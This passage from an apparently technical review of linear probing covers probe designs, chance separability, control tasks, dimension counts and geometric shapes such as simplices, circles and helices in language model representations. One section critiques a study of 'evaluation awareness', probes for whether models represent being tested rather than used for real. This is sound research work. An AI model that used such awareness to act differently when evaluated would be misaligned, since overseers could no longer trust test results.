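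Wu and Papyan also report that the variation within classes shrinks as models grow, but their measure may exaggerate this. It divides the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling every activation cuts the measure to a quarter without changing the geometry. The class means were longer in wider models. Abrahao found that a measure of this type had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

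Abrahao instead divided the total variance into shares, which do not depend on scale. The study covered 14 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It grouped the representations by the token that came next, and clustered those tokens into ten categories.

| Source of variance | Share in 13 of the 14 models |
|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% |
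| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% |
| Different categories | 4–12% |

In the other model, GPT-2 XL, the class means lay almost on a line and the first share was 69%. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, so larger models do not appear closer to collapse.

Part of the reason is that a language model has to predict probabilities. Two contexts may precede the same token and still differ in which other tokens could have followed. If every context in a category had the same representation, the model would have to divide the probability among the category's tokens in the same way every time. For a category of two tokens, Abrahao proves that

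D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R².

D is the average squared distance of the representations from their mean, and q is the average probability of the first token relative to the second. I measures how much information the context gives about the model's choice between the two tokens, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the tokens' rows of output weights. Whenever the choice depends on context, I is above zero, so the representations cannot shrink to a single point.

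A direct test agreed with the theory for all 286 pairs of tokens. But the median variance along the relevant direction was 21 times the theory's lower bound, so the bound explains why some variation must remain but not why there is so much. A linear probe can still work well when a large share of the variance is within classes, since that variance may lie mostly in directions the probe does not use.

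Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with one correct answer per context. In one language, two colours and four shapes gave eight labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, representations were more similar if their labels shared a colour or a shape. Later, the classes moved towards equal spacing, regardless of shared colours or shapes. In the ideal case, the early arrangement has separate shifts for colour and shape and spans 1 + 3 = 4 dimensions, while eight equally spaced classes span 7.

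Real language models developed differently. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and then fell to 5–7%. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

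## Designing and comparing two-class and many-class probes

To read K classes from a representation, a researcher can train one softmax probe, K yes-or-no probes, or a separate probe for every pair of classes. These designs use different numbers of directions, and a class may be linearly readable with one design but not another. Accuracy also depends on K, so the classes may be equally well separated when a two-class probe reaches 95% accuracy and a ten-class probe reaches 77%.

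### Three ways to probe K classes

A softmax probe fits all K rows of weights together. A one-vs-rest set has K two-class probes, each separating one class from all the others, and predicts the class with the highest score. A pairwise set has a two-class probe for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of classes, trained only on examples of those two classes, and predicts the class that wins the most comparisons.

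The table gives the number of weights and constants for d = 4,096. No design can use more than d directions.

| Design | Ten classes | 100 classes | Most directions for K classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 40,970 | 409,700 | K − 1 |
| One-vs-rest, each with its own threshold | 40,970 | 409,700 | K |
| Pairwise | 184,365 | 20,280,150 | K(K − 1)/2 |

For ten Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the 45 directions that best separate each pair of classes span at most nine dimensions, as do the directions perpendicular to a softmax probe's boundaries. On a finite dataset, sampling noise changes each of the 45 estimated directions differently, so together they can span more than nine dimensions. Counting the directions in a pairwise set therefore overstates how many the classes need.

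Pairwise probes can also give inconsistent rankings. On the same input, one may rank sport above cooking, another cooking above law, and a third law above sport. A softmax probe cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each class a single score.

### The middle class of three on a line

One-vs-rest probes can fail on classes that a softmax probe separates perfectly, such as the three topics once the law texts have moved halfway between the other two. The score t = 5h₁ − h₂ − 2h₃ is then at most −1 for cooking, between 2 and 8 for law and at least 11 for sport. A softmax probe can use these three scores:

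cooking: −t − 0.5; law: 0; sport: t − 8.5.

Law wins whenever t lies between −0.5 and 8.5, so the probe classifies all twelve texts correctly.

A yes-or-no probe for law fails because it has only one threshold. In logistic regression, the slope of the loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between the mean of the law texts and the mean of the other eight texts. These means are equal and the loss is convex, so zero weights are the best solution, and the probe gives every text a one-in-three probability of being about law. A researcher who trained only this probe might wrongly conclude that the layer does not encode the topic.

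Picking the class whose probe gives the highest output can still identify texts from the middle class, law. The sport and cooking probes can both give law texts a probability near zero, which leaves the law probe's constant 1/3 as the highest. This doesn't work if the probes use least squares, which fits a target of 1 for the class and 0 for the rest. The three outputs then sum to 1 for every text, and the law output is always 1/3. The other two sum to 2/3, so at least one of them is 1/3 or higher, and the law output can at best tie for highest.

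This problem does not arise when the class means form a simplex, because a hyperplane can separate each corner from the rest. It is more likely with ordered classes, such as ages or ratings. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random integers, each drawn from a normal distribution with one of nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. A softmax probe identified the mean from the model's activations with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

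Sarfati and colleagues also considered one-vs-rest probes, but found them less efficient at separating one class from all the others and used softmax instead. They observed this in practice but gave no measured comparison. The likely reason is that the representations lay along a smooth curve in order of the mean, so every inner class had a neighbour on each side. A hyperplane has little room to cut off one inner class when the curve bends gently.

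They trained a probe to distinguish 300 from 350, but it worked only on nearby pairs of means, which they interpret as a sign that the curve bends. A drop in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a threshold between 300 and 350 would be in the wrong place for 600 and 650 even on a straight line. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it better tests whether a direction transfers. The cosines between their probes' weight rows, which fell smoothly as the means grew further apart, do not depend on a threshold either.

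### Accuracy falls as the number of classes grows

Suppose that K equally common Gaussian classes are all the same distance apart and have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One way to arrange them is to put each class mean on its own axis, at a distance a from the origin. The best probe then picks the class with the largest coordinate. If the correct class's coordinate is z, the probe is right when the other K − 1 coordinates are all below z, so

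accuracy = ∫ φ(z − a) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and the integral runs over all z. For two classes this equals Φ(a/√2). An accuracy of 95% for every pair therefore requires a ≈ 2.33, which puts the means 3.29 standard deviations apart.

In the table, that distance stays fixed as the number of classes, K, increases. The corrected column is (accuracy − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The last column is for classes placed on a line instead, with the same distance between neighbours.

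| Classes | Accuracy, equally spaced | Corrected for guessing | Accuracy on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.87 | 93% |
| 10 | 77% | 0.74 | 91% |
| 100 | 44% | 0.43 | 90% |

When all classes are equally far from one another, accuracy falls as classes are added, because each new class is another chance for noise to produce a score higher than the correct one. When classes lie along a line, each has at most two close neighbours however many classes there are, so accuracy levels off at 90%. Correcting for guessing does not make the rows comparable, because it removes only the successes expected from random guesses.

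A fairer comparison averages accuracy over all pairs of classes. For each pair, the researcher takes the test examples of those two classes and compares only their two scores. In the equally spaced model, the average accuracy is 95% for any K, and the corresponding AUROC is 0.99. The lowest pairwise values are also worth reporting, because an average over the 4,950 pairs among 100 classes can hide a few that the probe cannot tell apart.

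If a paper gives only the overall accuracy, a reader can solve the integral for a. For example, a ten-class accuracy of 90% corresponds to about 98% per pair if the classes are roughly equally spaced.

Researchers can also measure how much information the predicted label gives about the true one. In the equally spaced model, this is 0.7 bits for two classes, 1.8 for ten and 1.9 for 100. By this measure, the 100-class probe is more informative at 44% accuracy than the two-class probe at 95%.

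One-vs-rest accuracy can be misleading. With ten equally common classes, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 0.5.

### Separation by chance

In a high-dimensional representation, a linear probe can fit its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Cover's 1965 formula, which an earlier section applied to class means, also covers individual examples. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of two-class labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

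L(N, d) = 2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)].

General position means that no three points share a line, no four share a plane, and so on up to hyperplanes.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each labelling that was separable before the new point arrived still allows at least one label for it. It allows both labels if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension from the problem, so

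L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1).

For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 14 of the 16 labellings, all but the exclusive-or and its reverse.

The total number of labellings is 2^N, and the sum reaches this total whenever N is at most d + 1. Every labelling of that many points is therefore separable, as Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, point out, and exactly half are separable when N = 2(d + 1). For d = 4,096 the change between these regimes is abrupt:

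| Training examples | Share of random labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained logistic probes on contradictory instructions, using 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. A hyperplane could almost certainly have separated those examples even with random labels, so a perfect fit to them would not have been evidence that the representations encode the real labels.

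Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, but real labels are not random. The forum-style 37steps article *curse of dimensionality* argues that this assumption makes such theories almost useless in practice. Reed and Marks note that two well-separated clusters can contain far more than 2d points and still be separable. Researchers can use Cover's count to identify when perfect training accuracy is no evidence of a relationship, but not to predict how a probe will perform on real labels.

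Real points may not be in general position either. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the theory to data that occupy a small part of the space. For hyperplanes through the origin, they prove that most labellings stop being separable when the number of points passes twice the smallest dimension that any substantial piece of the data spans. If all the representations lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, this threshold would be 100 points, whether the layer had 500 dimensions or 5,000. But real activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, and an unregularised probe can use large weights to exploit tiny variations. Projecting onto fewer dimensions before training, or penalising large weights, limits this.

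Each additional class gives a softmax probe another 4,097 numbers to fit. A ten-class probe has 36,873 after the shared row is subtracted, compared with 4,097 for two classes. A perfect fit is still guaranteed only up to d + 1 examples. Up to that point, each row can score examples of its own class 1 and all others 0. With one more example, the probe cannot fit every labelling, even if only two of the classes are used. But the probe can memorise more per example as classes are added, from one bit with two classes to 3.3 bits with ten.

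Pairwise probes fit noise especially easily because each one is trained on only part of the data. If 10,000 examples are split equally among ten random labels, each pair of labels has 2,000 examples, well below the 4,097 parameters in each probe. All 45 probes can then separate their training data perfectly, whereas a single two-class probe has practically no chance of fitting random labels on all 10,000 examples.

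### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on new examples exposes this kind of overfitting, but a probe can also succeed on new examples by memorising something other than the property of interest. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe could memorise the usual tag of each word. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so this strategy works even if the representation encodes the word's identity but no grammatical information.

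*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can memorise tags for individual words. Its control task gives every distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

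They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The nonlinear probes gained only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 20 on the random one. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, and restricting its weights to rank 10 raised selectivity to 33.0 while lowering accuracy by 0.2 points. Dropout, which is meant to limit overfitting by randomly hiding some of the inputs during training, did not reliably help the nonlinear probes.

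Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there. On an untrained version of the network, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy but a selectivity of only 20.6.

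Hewitt and Liang's control task is informative because words keep the same random labels in the training and test sets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs. If every example had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new examples better than chance, and selectivity would only measure how far the probe beats guessing on the real task.

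Even so, results from the control task can be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike real language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the study, though it compared well on the other tests. The paper questions whether success on the control must come from the probe alone, because the representation already contains the word's identity, which is all the control requires.

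Selectivity also depends on the number of classes. Guessing scores 50% on a control task with two balanced classes, so selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points, compared with about 90 for ten balanced classes. Publishing accuracy on both the task and the control lets readers see how much of the difference in selectivity between two probes comes from the number of classes.

A control can test for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves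 the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between states and labels.

All 50 probes at the main layers had higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled labels, so they detected more than position. The average gain was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B.

### Random directions as a baseline

Another simple check for a two-class probe is to replace its direction with a random one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which tests whether six open-weight models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They computed each direction as the difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They then scored 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real chatbot conversations.

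At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. Random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer.

The average over random directions is uninformative, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the average is 0.5 for any dataset. The spread is what matters. Let Δ be the difference between the class means and T the total variance within a class, summed over all dimensions. If no few directions dominate that variance, a random direction has an AUROC of about

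Φ(g‖Δ‖ / √(2T)),

where g is a standard Gaussian random number. When ‖Δ‖² equals T, a typical random direction already reaches 0.76, or 0.24 if it points the other way. The results of Heidari and colleagues were tightly concentrated around 0.5, so the gap between their two groups of prompts was small relative to the total variance, and an arbitrary direction would not have found it.

This check does not show that the probe detected awareness of being tested. The benchmark prompts and the conversations also differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, and a direction sensitive to any of these could separate them. The 16 pairs have matched wording, which makes it less likely that the probe's direction is sensitive to these differences. A stricter baseline would use directions from equally well-matched pairs about an irrelevant property, such as politeness.

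They also tested whether the probe's score predicts how strongly a model's answer mentions being tested, as rated by another language model. The baseline was the strongest correlation from ten random directions. The probe beat it in only two of the six models, with correlations of 0.188 against 0.134 and 0.159 against 0.124. If the probe's direction were no better than a random one, it would beat all ten about one time in 11, and it would do so in two or more of six models about 10% of the time. The evidence that the probe predicts these mentions is therefore weak.

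A fair random baseline uses as many directions as the probe does. If we project onto r random directions and fit a new probe there, the squared separation between two class means is roughly r times what a single random direction gives. A ten-class probe uses nine directions, so it should be compared with a probe fitted on nine random directions.

### Plotting on a probe's axes

A histogram of the training examples along a probe's own direction nearly always shows two separate groups. With at most d + 1 examples in general position, any labeling has a direction that places all examples of one class at exactly +1 and all examples of the other at exactly −1.

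The difference of means, a much simpler method, can create the same illusion. Suppose the representations are Gaussian noise with the same variance in each of d dimensions, and two labels are assigned at random, each to n examples. The two sample means differ by chance in every dimension, and these differences add up. Along the line between the means, the two groups are about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart. For d = 4,096, that is 9 standard deviations with 100 examples per class and 2.9 with 1,000. For new examples from the same source, the expected gap along that line is zero.

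Activations with a few dominant directions behave as if they had fewer dimensions, which makes the false gap smaller. In either case, the safe procedure is to fit the direction on one part of the data and plot a different part.

With more than three classes, a two-dimensional plot may have to leave out part of the arrangement of the class means. If the K means form a regular simplex, they spread equally across K − 1 dimensions, so a plane can show at most 2/(K − 1) of the spread. This limit is 100% for three classes, 67% for four, 22% for ten and 2% for 100.

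The plot can also show false relationships between classes. In the earlier example of four text classes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every pair is √8, or about 2.8, apart. Plotting only the first two coordinates gives a square with diagonals of √8 but sides of only 2, so formal French looks closer to informal French than to informal English. The exclusive-or grouping also looks inseparable, although the omitted third coordinate separates it perfectly.

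If the class means lie in a plane, as points on a circle do, a two-dimensional plot can show their arrangement without loss. The caption can state what share of the spread between class means the two axes capture, so that readers can tell whether the plot leaves anything out.

If a straight line separates held-out examples of two classes in a plot whose axes are weighted sums of the activations, a linear probe can separate those examples in the full representation. Classes that overlap in the plot may still be separable along a direction it doesn't show. A grid of pairwise AUROCs on held-out data, with 45 entries for ten classes, avoids this limitation because each pair can have its own direction.

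## How many dimensions categories occupy in language models

A probe for 45 part-of-speech tags can use up to 44 dimensions, but in the language models ELMo and BERT, 4 to 10 dimensions are enough to get within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy. That number depends on how much accuracy the researcher will give up and how much noise surrounds each class. The class means for days of the week lie on a circle and those for numerical quantities lie on curves, while the means of K unordered categories can take up all K − 1 dimensions.

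### Limiting a probe's rank

To measure how many dimensions a probe needs, a researcher limits how many it can use:

1. Train a probe on the full representation and record its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Choose a small number d′. Train a matrix that turns the representation into d′ numbers, together with a probe that receives only those numbers.
3. Raise d′ until the held-out accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best accuracy.
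4. Repeat the search with the arbitrary labels of a control task. If these need equally few dimensions, the low count is not specific to the property.

For a linear probe, step 2 writes the K × d weight matrix as a K × d′ matrix times a d′ × d matrix, which limits its rank to d′. Fitting this product is no longer convex, so training can miss the best projection, and the search may overestimate how many dimensions the probe needs.

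Hernandez and Andreas (2021) were the first to use this procedure systematically, in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. They set the tolerance at 5 points and tried every d′ from 1 to 32, then doubled d′. Their probe fed the d′ numbers into a small nonlinear network. The table gives accuracy and number of dimensions for 45 part-of-speech tags and for the random word tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

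| Layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, word embeddings | 92% in 6 | 95% in 256 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 93% in 5 | 88% in 256 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 93% in 6 | 82% in 256 |
| BERT, word embeddings | 81% in 4 | 77% in 26 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 84% in 5 | 80% in 128 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 88% in 6 | 80% in 128 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 88% in 7 | 75% in 256 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 85% in 10 | 68% in 256 |

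The random tags show that the representations themselves use more than a few dimensions. The tags also exaggerate the contrast, because only a nonlinear readout can produce a count above 44.

Hernandez and Andreas found similar counts for grammatical relations between pairs of words, such as subject and object. Distinguishing 45 of these relations took 3 to 6 dimensions, and predicting which word another word depends on took 11 to 21. For the second task, predicting the control labels took fewer dimensions than predicting the real ones in every BERT layer. They suspect that this control was too easy because it had only three labels.

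A low dimension count also means little if the best probe is inaccurate. In some layers of an untrained BERT, three dimensions were enough for the grammatical relations, but the probe was right only about 12% of the time.

### Why so few dimensions are enough for 45 tags

On ELMo's first layer, a purely linear probe scored 97% with no limit on dimensions and 94% when restricted to five. Hernandez and Andreas chose five by searching with a nonlinear readout, and did not repeat the search for linear probes. But with the 4 to 10 dimensions chosen this way, linear probes lost at most 4 points in any of the eight layers, which is within the 5-point tolerance.

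A nonlinear readout can need fewer dimensions than a linear softmax probe, because it can assign one tag to several separate regions, while the linear probe gives each tag a single convex region. With the same number of dimensions, the two readouts scored within about 1 point of each other on the real tags. But on the random tags, in 256 dimensions of ELMo's first layer, the nonlinear readout scored 88% and the linear one 72%.

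A tagger only needs to give the correct tag the highest score, which is possible in two dimensions if the noise is low enough. All 44 dimensions are necessary only under strict conditions, such as equal distances between all pairs of tags. The nonlinear readout therefore doesn't explain why the count is far below 44.

A calculation with 16 classes shows how much depends on the noise. Suppose the class means are all equally far apart, so they span 15 dimensions, and the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction. One projection onto four dimensions places the means at the corners of a four-dimensional cube.

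| Distance between any two means | Distance between neighbours after projection | Accuracy in 15 dimensions | Accuracy in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1 standard deviations | 5 | 100% | 97.5% |
| 7.1 standard deviations | 2.5 | 99.7% | 64% |

In the first row, a search with a 5-point tolerance would report four dimensions or fewer, even though the class means span 15. The search can therefore return a low count because the class means span few dimensions, or only because they are far apart relative to the noise.

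The number of dimensions needed also depends on how large a loss is acceptable. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on the same ELMo layer lost 0.2 points when they restricted it to rank 10. Five dimensions are therefore enough for a tolerance of 5 points, and ten are enough for a tolerance of 1 point.

Rare tags barely affect the dimension count, because accuracy weights each tag by how often it occurs. If the frequencies of 45 tags follow Zipf's law, with the k-th most common tag 1/k as frequent as the most common, the eight rarest tags make up 4.4% of the words. A probe could get all eight wrong and still score within 5 percentage points of a perfect one. Averaging accuracy over tags instead of words would prevent this.

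The tags can share dimensions because some of them have attributes in common. Each of the four noun tags is either singular or plural and either common or proper. If each attribute shifts the class mean independently of the other, the four means span two dimensions instead of three. To look for this kind of sharing, Hernandez and Andreas merged all tags except the nouns, or all except the verbs, into one class, then searched for a smaller subspace inside the one they had found for all 45 tags. Where they found one, it had about half as many dimensions. They found none for the nouns in BERT's word embeddings or in its layers 1 and 4.

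A probe that uses few dimensions can still depend on many neurons. Hernandez and Andreas switched off the inputs of a ten-dimensional probe one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, and found that the probe needed more than half of BERT's 768 activations to stay within the tolerance. They did not retrain the probe as they removed inputs, and a better search might find a smaller set.

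### Other rules for counting

Some researchers set a threshold on variance instead of accuracy. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) computes the covariance between a model's activations and the target variable, and keeps the fewest directions that account for 98% of the covariance's squared size. The paper tests this subspace by transplanting it between prompts, which recovers most of the lost performance. This rule is quick because it doesn't require training a series of probes, but it can drop a direction that varies little and still separates two classes.

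*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests how well probes with different numbers of dimensions separate a language model's correct answers from incorrect ones. On all 11 models, the probes did best with 2 to 8 dimensions and got worse with more. For GPT-2, the score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. The paper concludes that the correctness signal has 2 to 8 dimensions.

A linear probe inside those dimensions still uses only one direction, so the sweep measures how large a space to search for that direction. The paper picks dimensions by partial least squares, which starts with the difference of means when there are two classes. Each further dimension lets the probe cancel more noise, as the Fisher direction does, but also increases the risk of overfitting. The best number of dimensions therefore depends on the number of labelled examples.

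### Different training runs use different subspaces

Two models may need the same number of dimensions for a task but use different ones. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) compared the subspaces that linear probes used. Each probe had as many dimensions as its task had classes, and the study did not search for a smaller number. It trained 2,610 probes, one for each of nine tasks on each of 58 snapshots from five BERT models. The models started from different random weights, and the snapshots spanned two million training steps.

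The angle between two subspaces is 0 degrees when they share a direction and 90 degrees when they are perpendicular. For the same task and training step, models with different starting weights had subspaces more than 80 degrees apart, roughly as far apart as random subspaces of similar sizes would be. Networks with different starting weights need not use the same coordinates, so the angle does not show that they represent grammar differently. Models with the same starting weights but slightly different training text had subspaces about 60 degrees apart.

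The subspaces also moved during training. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, they rotated by about 45 degrees from one snapshot to the next, and near the end by 5 to 20 degrees. The probes' scores for part-of-speech tags had nearly levelled off by step 10,000, so they did not reflect the later movement. The depth at which information was most useful to the probes was much more consistent between models. Anyone who wants to reuse a measured subspace in another model, or in a later version of the same one, has to fit it again.

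### Unordered categories and simplices

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose that language models represent categories without a natural order, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as a polytope with one corner per category. They studied the output layers of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, where each token has its own row of weights. They centred these rows and rescaled them to have equal variance in every direction (whitening) before measuring.

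Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories that each had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They applied a variant of Fisher's method to 70% of each category's words to estimate a vector on which members should score 1 and other words 0. The remaining 30% of the words scored close to 1 on average, but close to 0 after Park and colleagues shuffled the weight rows among the tokens, so the vectors reflect the categories' meaning.

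According to a summary of the work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, k categories form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. This assumption nearly implies the result, because k probabilities have k − 1 independent log-odds, and a softmax layer needs a separate dimension to vary each one freely.

Adding a vector v that makes an output more likely to be about an animal should not favour birds over mammals. Adding v to the final representation changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of v with the difference between their weight rows, so v must be perpendicular to differences that separate birds from mammals. Park and colleagues derive that, because birds and mammals are both animals, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal".

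They checked this by adding the direction for a broad contrast and computing the average change in log-odds for that contrast and for a narrower one beneath it:

| Direction added | Change for that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

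The averages in the last column are small, but the changes for individual token pairs had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5. All of these numbers depend only on the output weights, not on the input text. The test therefore confirms the geometry of the output layer but does not cover earlier layers.

A hierarchy of this kind does not by itself reduce the number of dimensions. Take three groups of four categories. The three groups form a triangle, which takes two dimensions, and the four categories in each group form a tetrahedron, which takes three. If all these parts are independent, the total is 2 + 3 × 3 = 11, which is again K − 1 for 12 classes. The total would be lower only if the groups shared directions, as common and proper nouns might share a direction that separates singular from plural.

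*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these shapes appear almost anywhere. Running the same code produced a simplex for categories made of unrelated words, and another for animals when the output weights were random. The vectors for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This happens because random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and whitening makes them more so.

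The objection is convincing for the simplices. A few vectors in 2,048 dimensions nearly always span as many dimensions as they can, so finding k − 1 dimensions reveals little about the model. The right angles have better support, because Park and colleagues ran two controls. Replacing a category's parent with a random category moved the cosine far from zero. Shuffling the weights also removed the right angle, but only when they estimated parent and child from separately chosen words.

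Later work suggests that the vectors do contain the hierarchy. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers which concepts fall under which others from their projections onto attribute directions. Its best F1 scores were 77.1 for a LLaMA model and 75.6 for a Gemma model, higher than the scores from random directions or class averages. F1 combines the share of inferred relations that are correct with the share of true relations found.

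### Days and months on circles

Days of the week and months of the year have a cyclical order, and language models represent each set as a circle. Seven days could span six dimensions and twelve months eleven, but a circle takes only two. Arranging them this way leaves a small margin between neighbours.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without looking for particular concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and plotted the activations rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2, three of 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in circular order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

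To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 144 similar questions about months.

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, which would give 7 and 12 correct answers, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

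For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues also reduced the activations at the word for the day to their five main directions of variation. They trained a linear map from these reduced activations to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7) for day number a. To swap Monday for Thursday, they moved the two circle coordinates to Thursday's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions.

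In the early layers, changing just two dimensions affected the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. It usually worked better than replacing all five main directions. Two dimensions therefore contain nearly all the information about the starting day or month that these models use in this task.

The dictionary's plane also transferred better to another layer than the directly trained one. Engels and colleagues fitted both on layer 8 of Mistral and applied them to layer 6. The new answer's score led the old one's by 2.32 with the dictionary's plane, while the two scores were only 0.03 apart on average with the trained plane.

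The circle can also represent times between the days. In Mistral, adding "very early on" before a day shifted its position on the circle towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next.

### Numbers on ribbons and curves

Numbers have an order and digits that repeat, and language models' representations of numbers combine the two. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, 2026) studied how three language models (GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) add and multiply numbers below 100. They recorded activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, and examined 108 concepts such as the units digit, the carry and the sum.

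Sampling noise can inflate the count of directions along which the class means differ. The count therefore included only the main directions with more spread than 99% of the corresponding directions from 1,000 random reshufflings of the labels. The median count was nine.

Within these dimensions, they compared named shapes with a smooth curve that has no repeating pattern. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, that shape was a torus or a ribbon, their name for a helix whose radius changes with the number. A helix suits the task because it advances as the number grows and completes one turn each time a digit repeats.

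Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belonged to its own concept by projecting out related concepts and checking whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases, and they classed the other 81% as inherited from the related concepts. For some concepts, this inheritance follows from the arithmetic. In 23 × 17, the product of the units digits, 21, determines the last digit of the answer. The class mean for each last digit is therefore a weighted average of the means for the units-digit products that end in that digit, so it lies in the subspace those means span. A probe for last digits would succeed even if the model had no separate representation of them.

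In interventions, changing only the directions the shape occupies, at most five, had about 61% of the effect of changing the whole probe subspace. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the other shapes did.

Quantities without repeating digits can lie on simpler curves. Sarfati and colleagues used a nine-class probe to identify the mean of a list of random integers. They found that the representations in Llama-3.2-1B form one smooth curve as the mean varies and another as the standard deviation varies. They could also estimate the probe's weights for a mean of 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. Separate categories such as cats and raccoons have no intermediate values to estimate this way. A few directions accounted for most of the variation among the probe's nine rows of weights, though the number of directions generally grew from layer to layer.

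In a causal test, steering the last layer halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 in a straight line, along the difference of means, produced predictions centred on 500 but far too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to the intended 100.

The output layer does not by itself require a curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the number n is

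μn/σ² − n²/(2σ²) + a constant,

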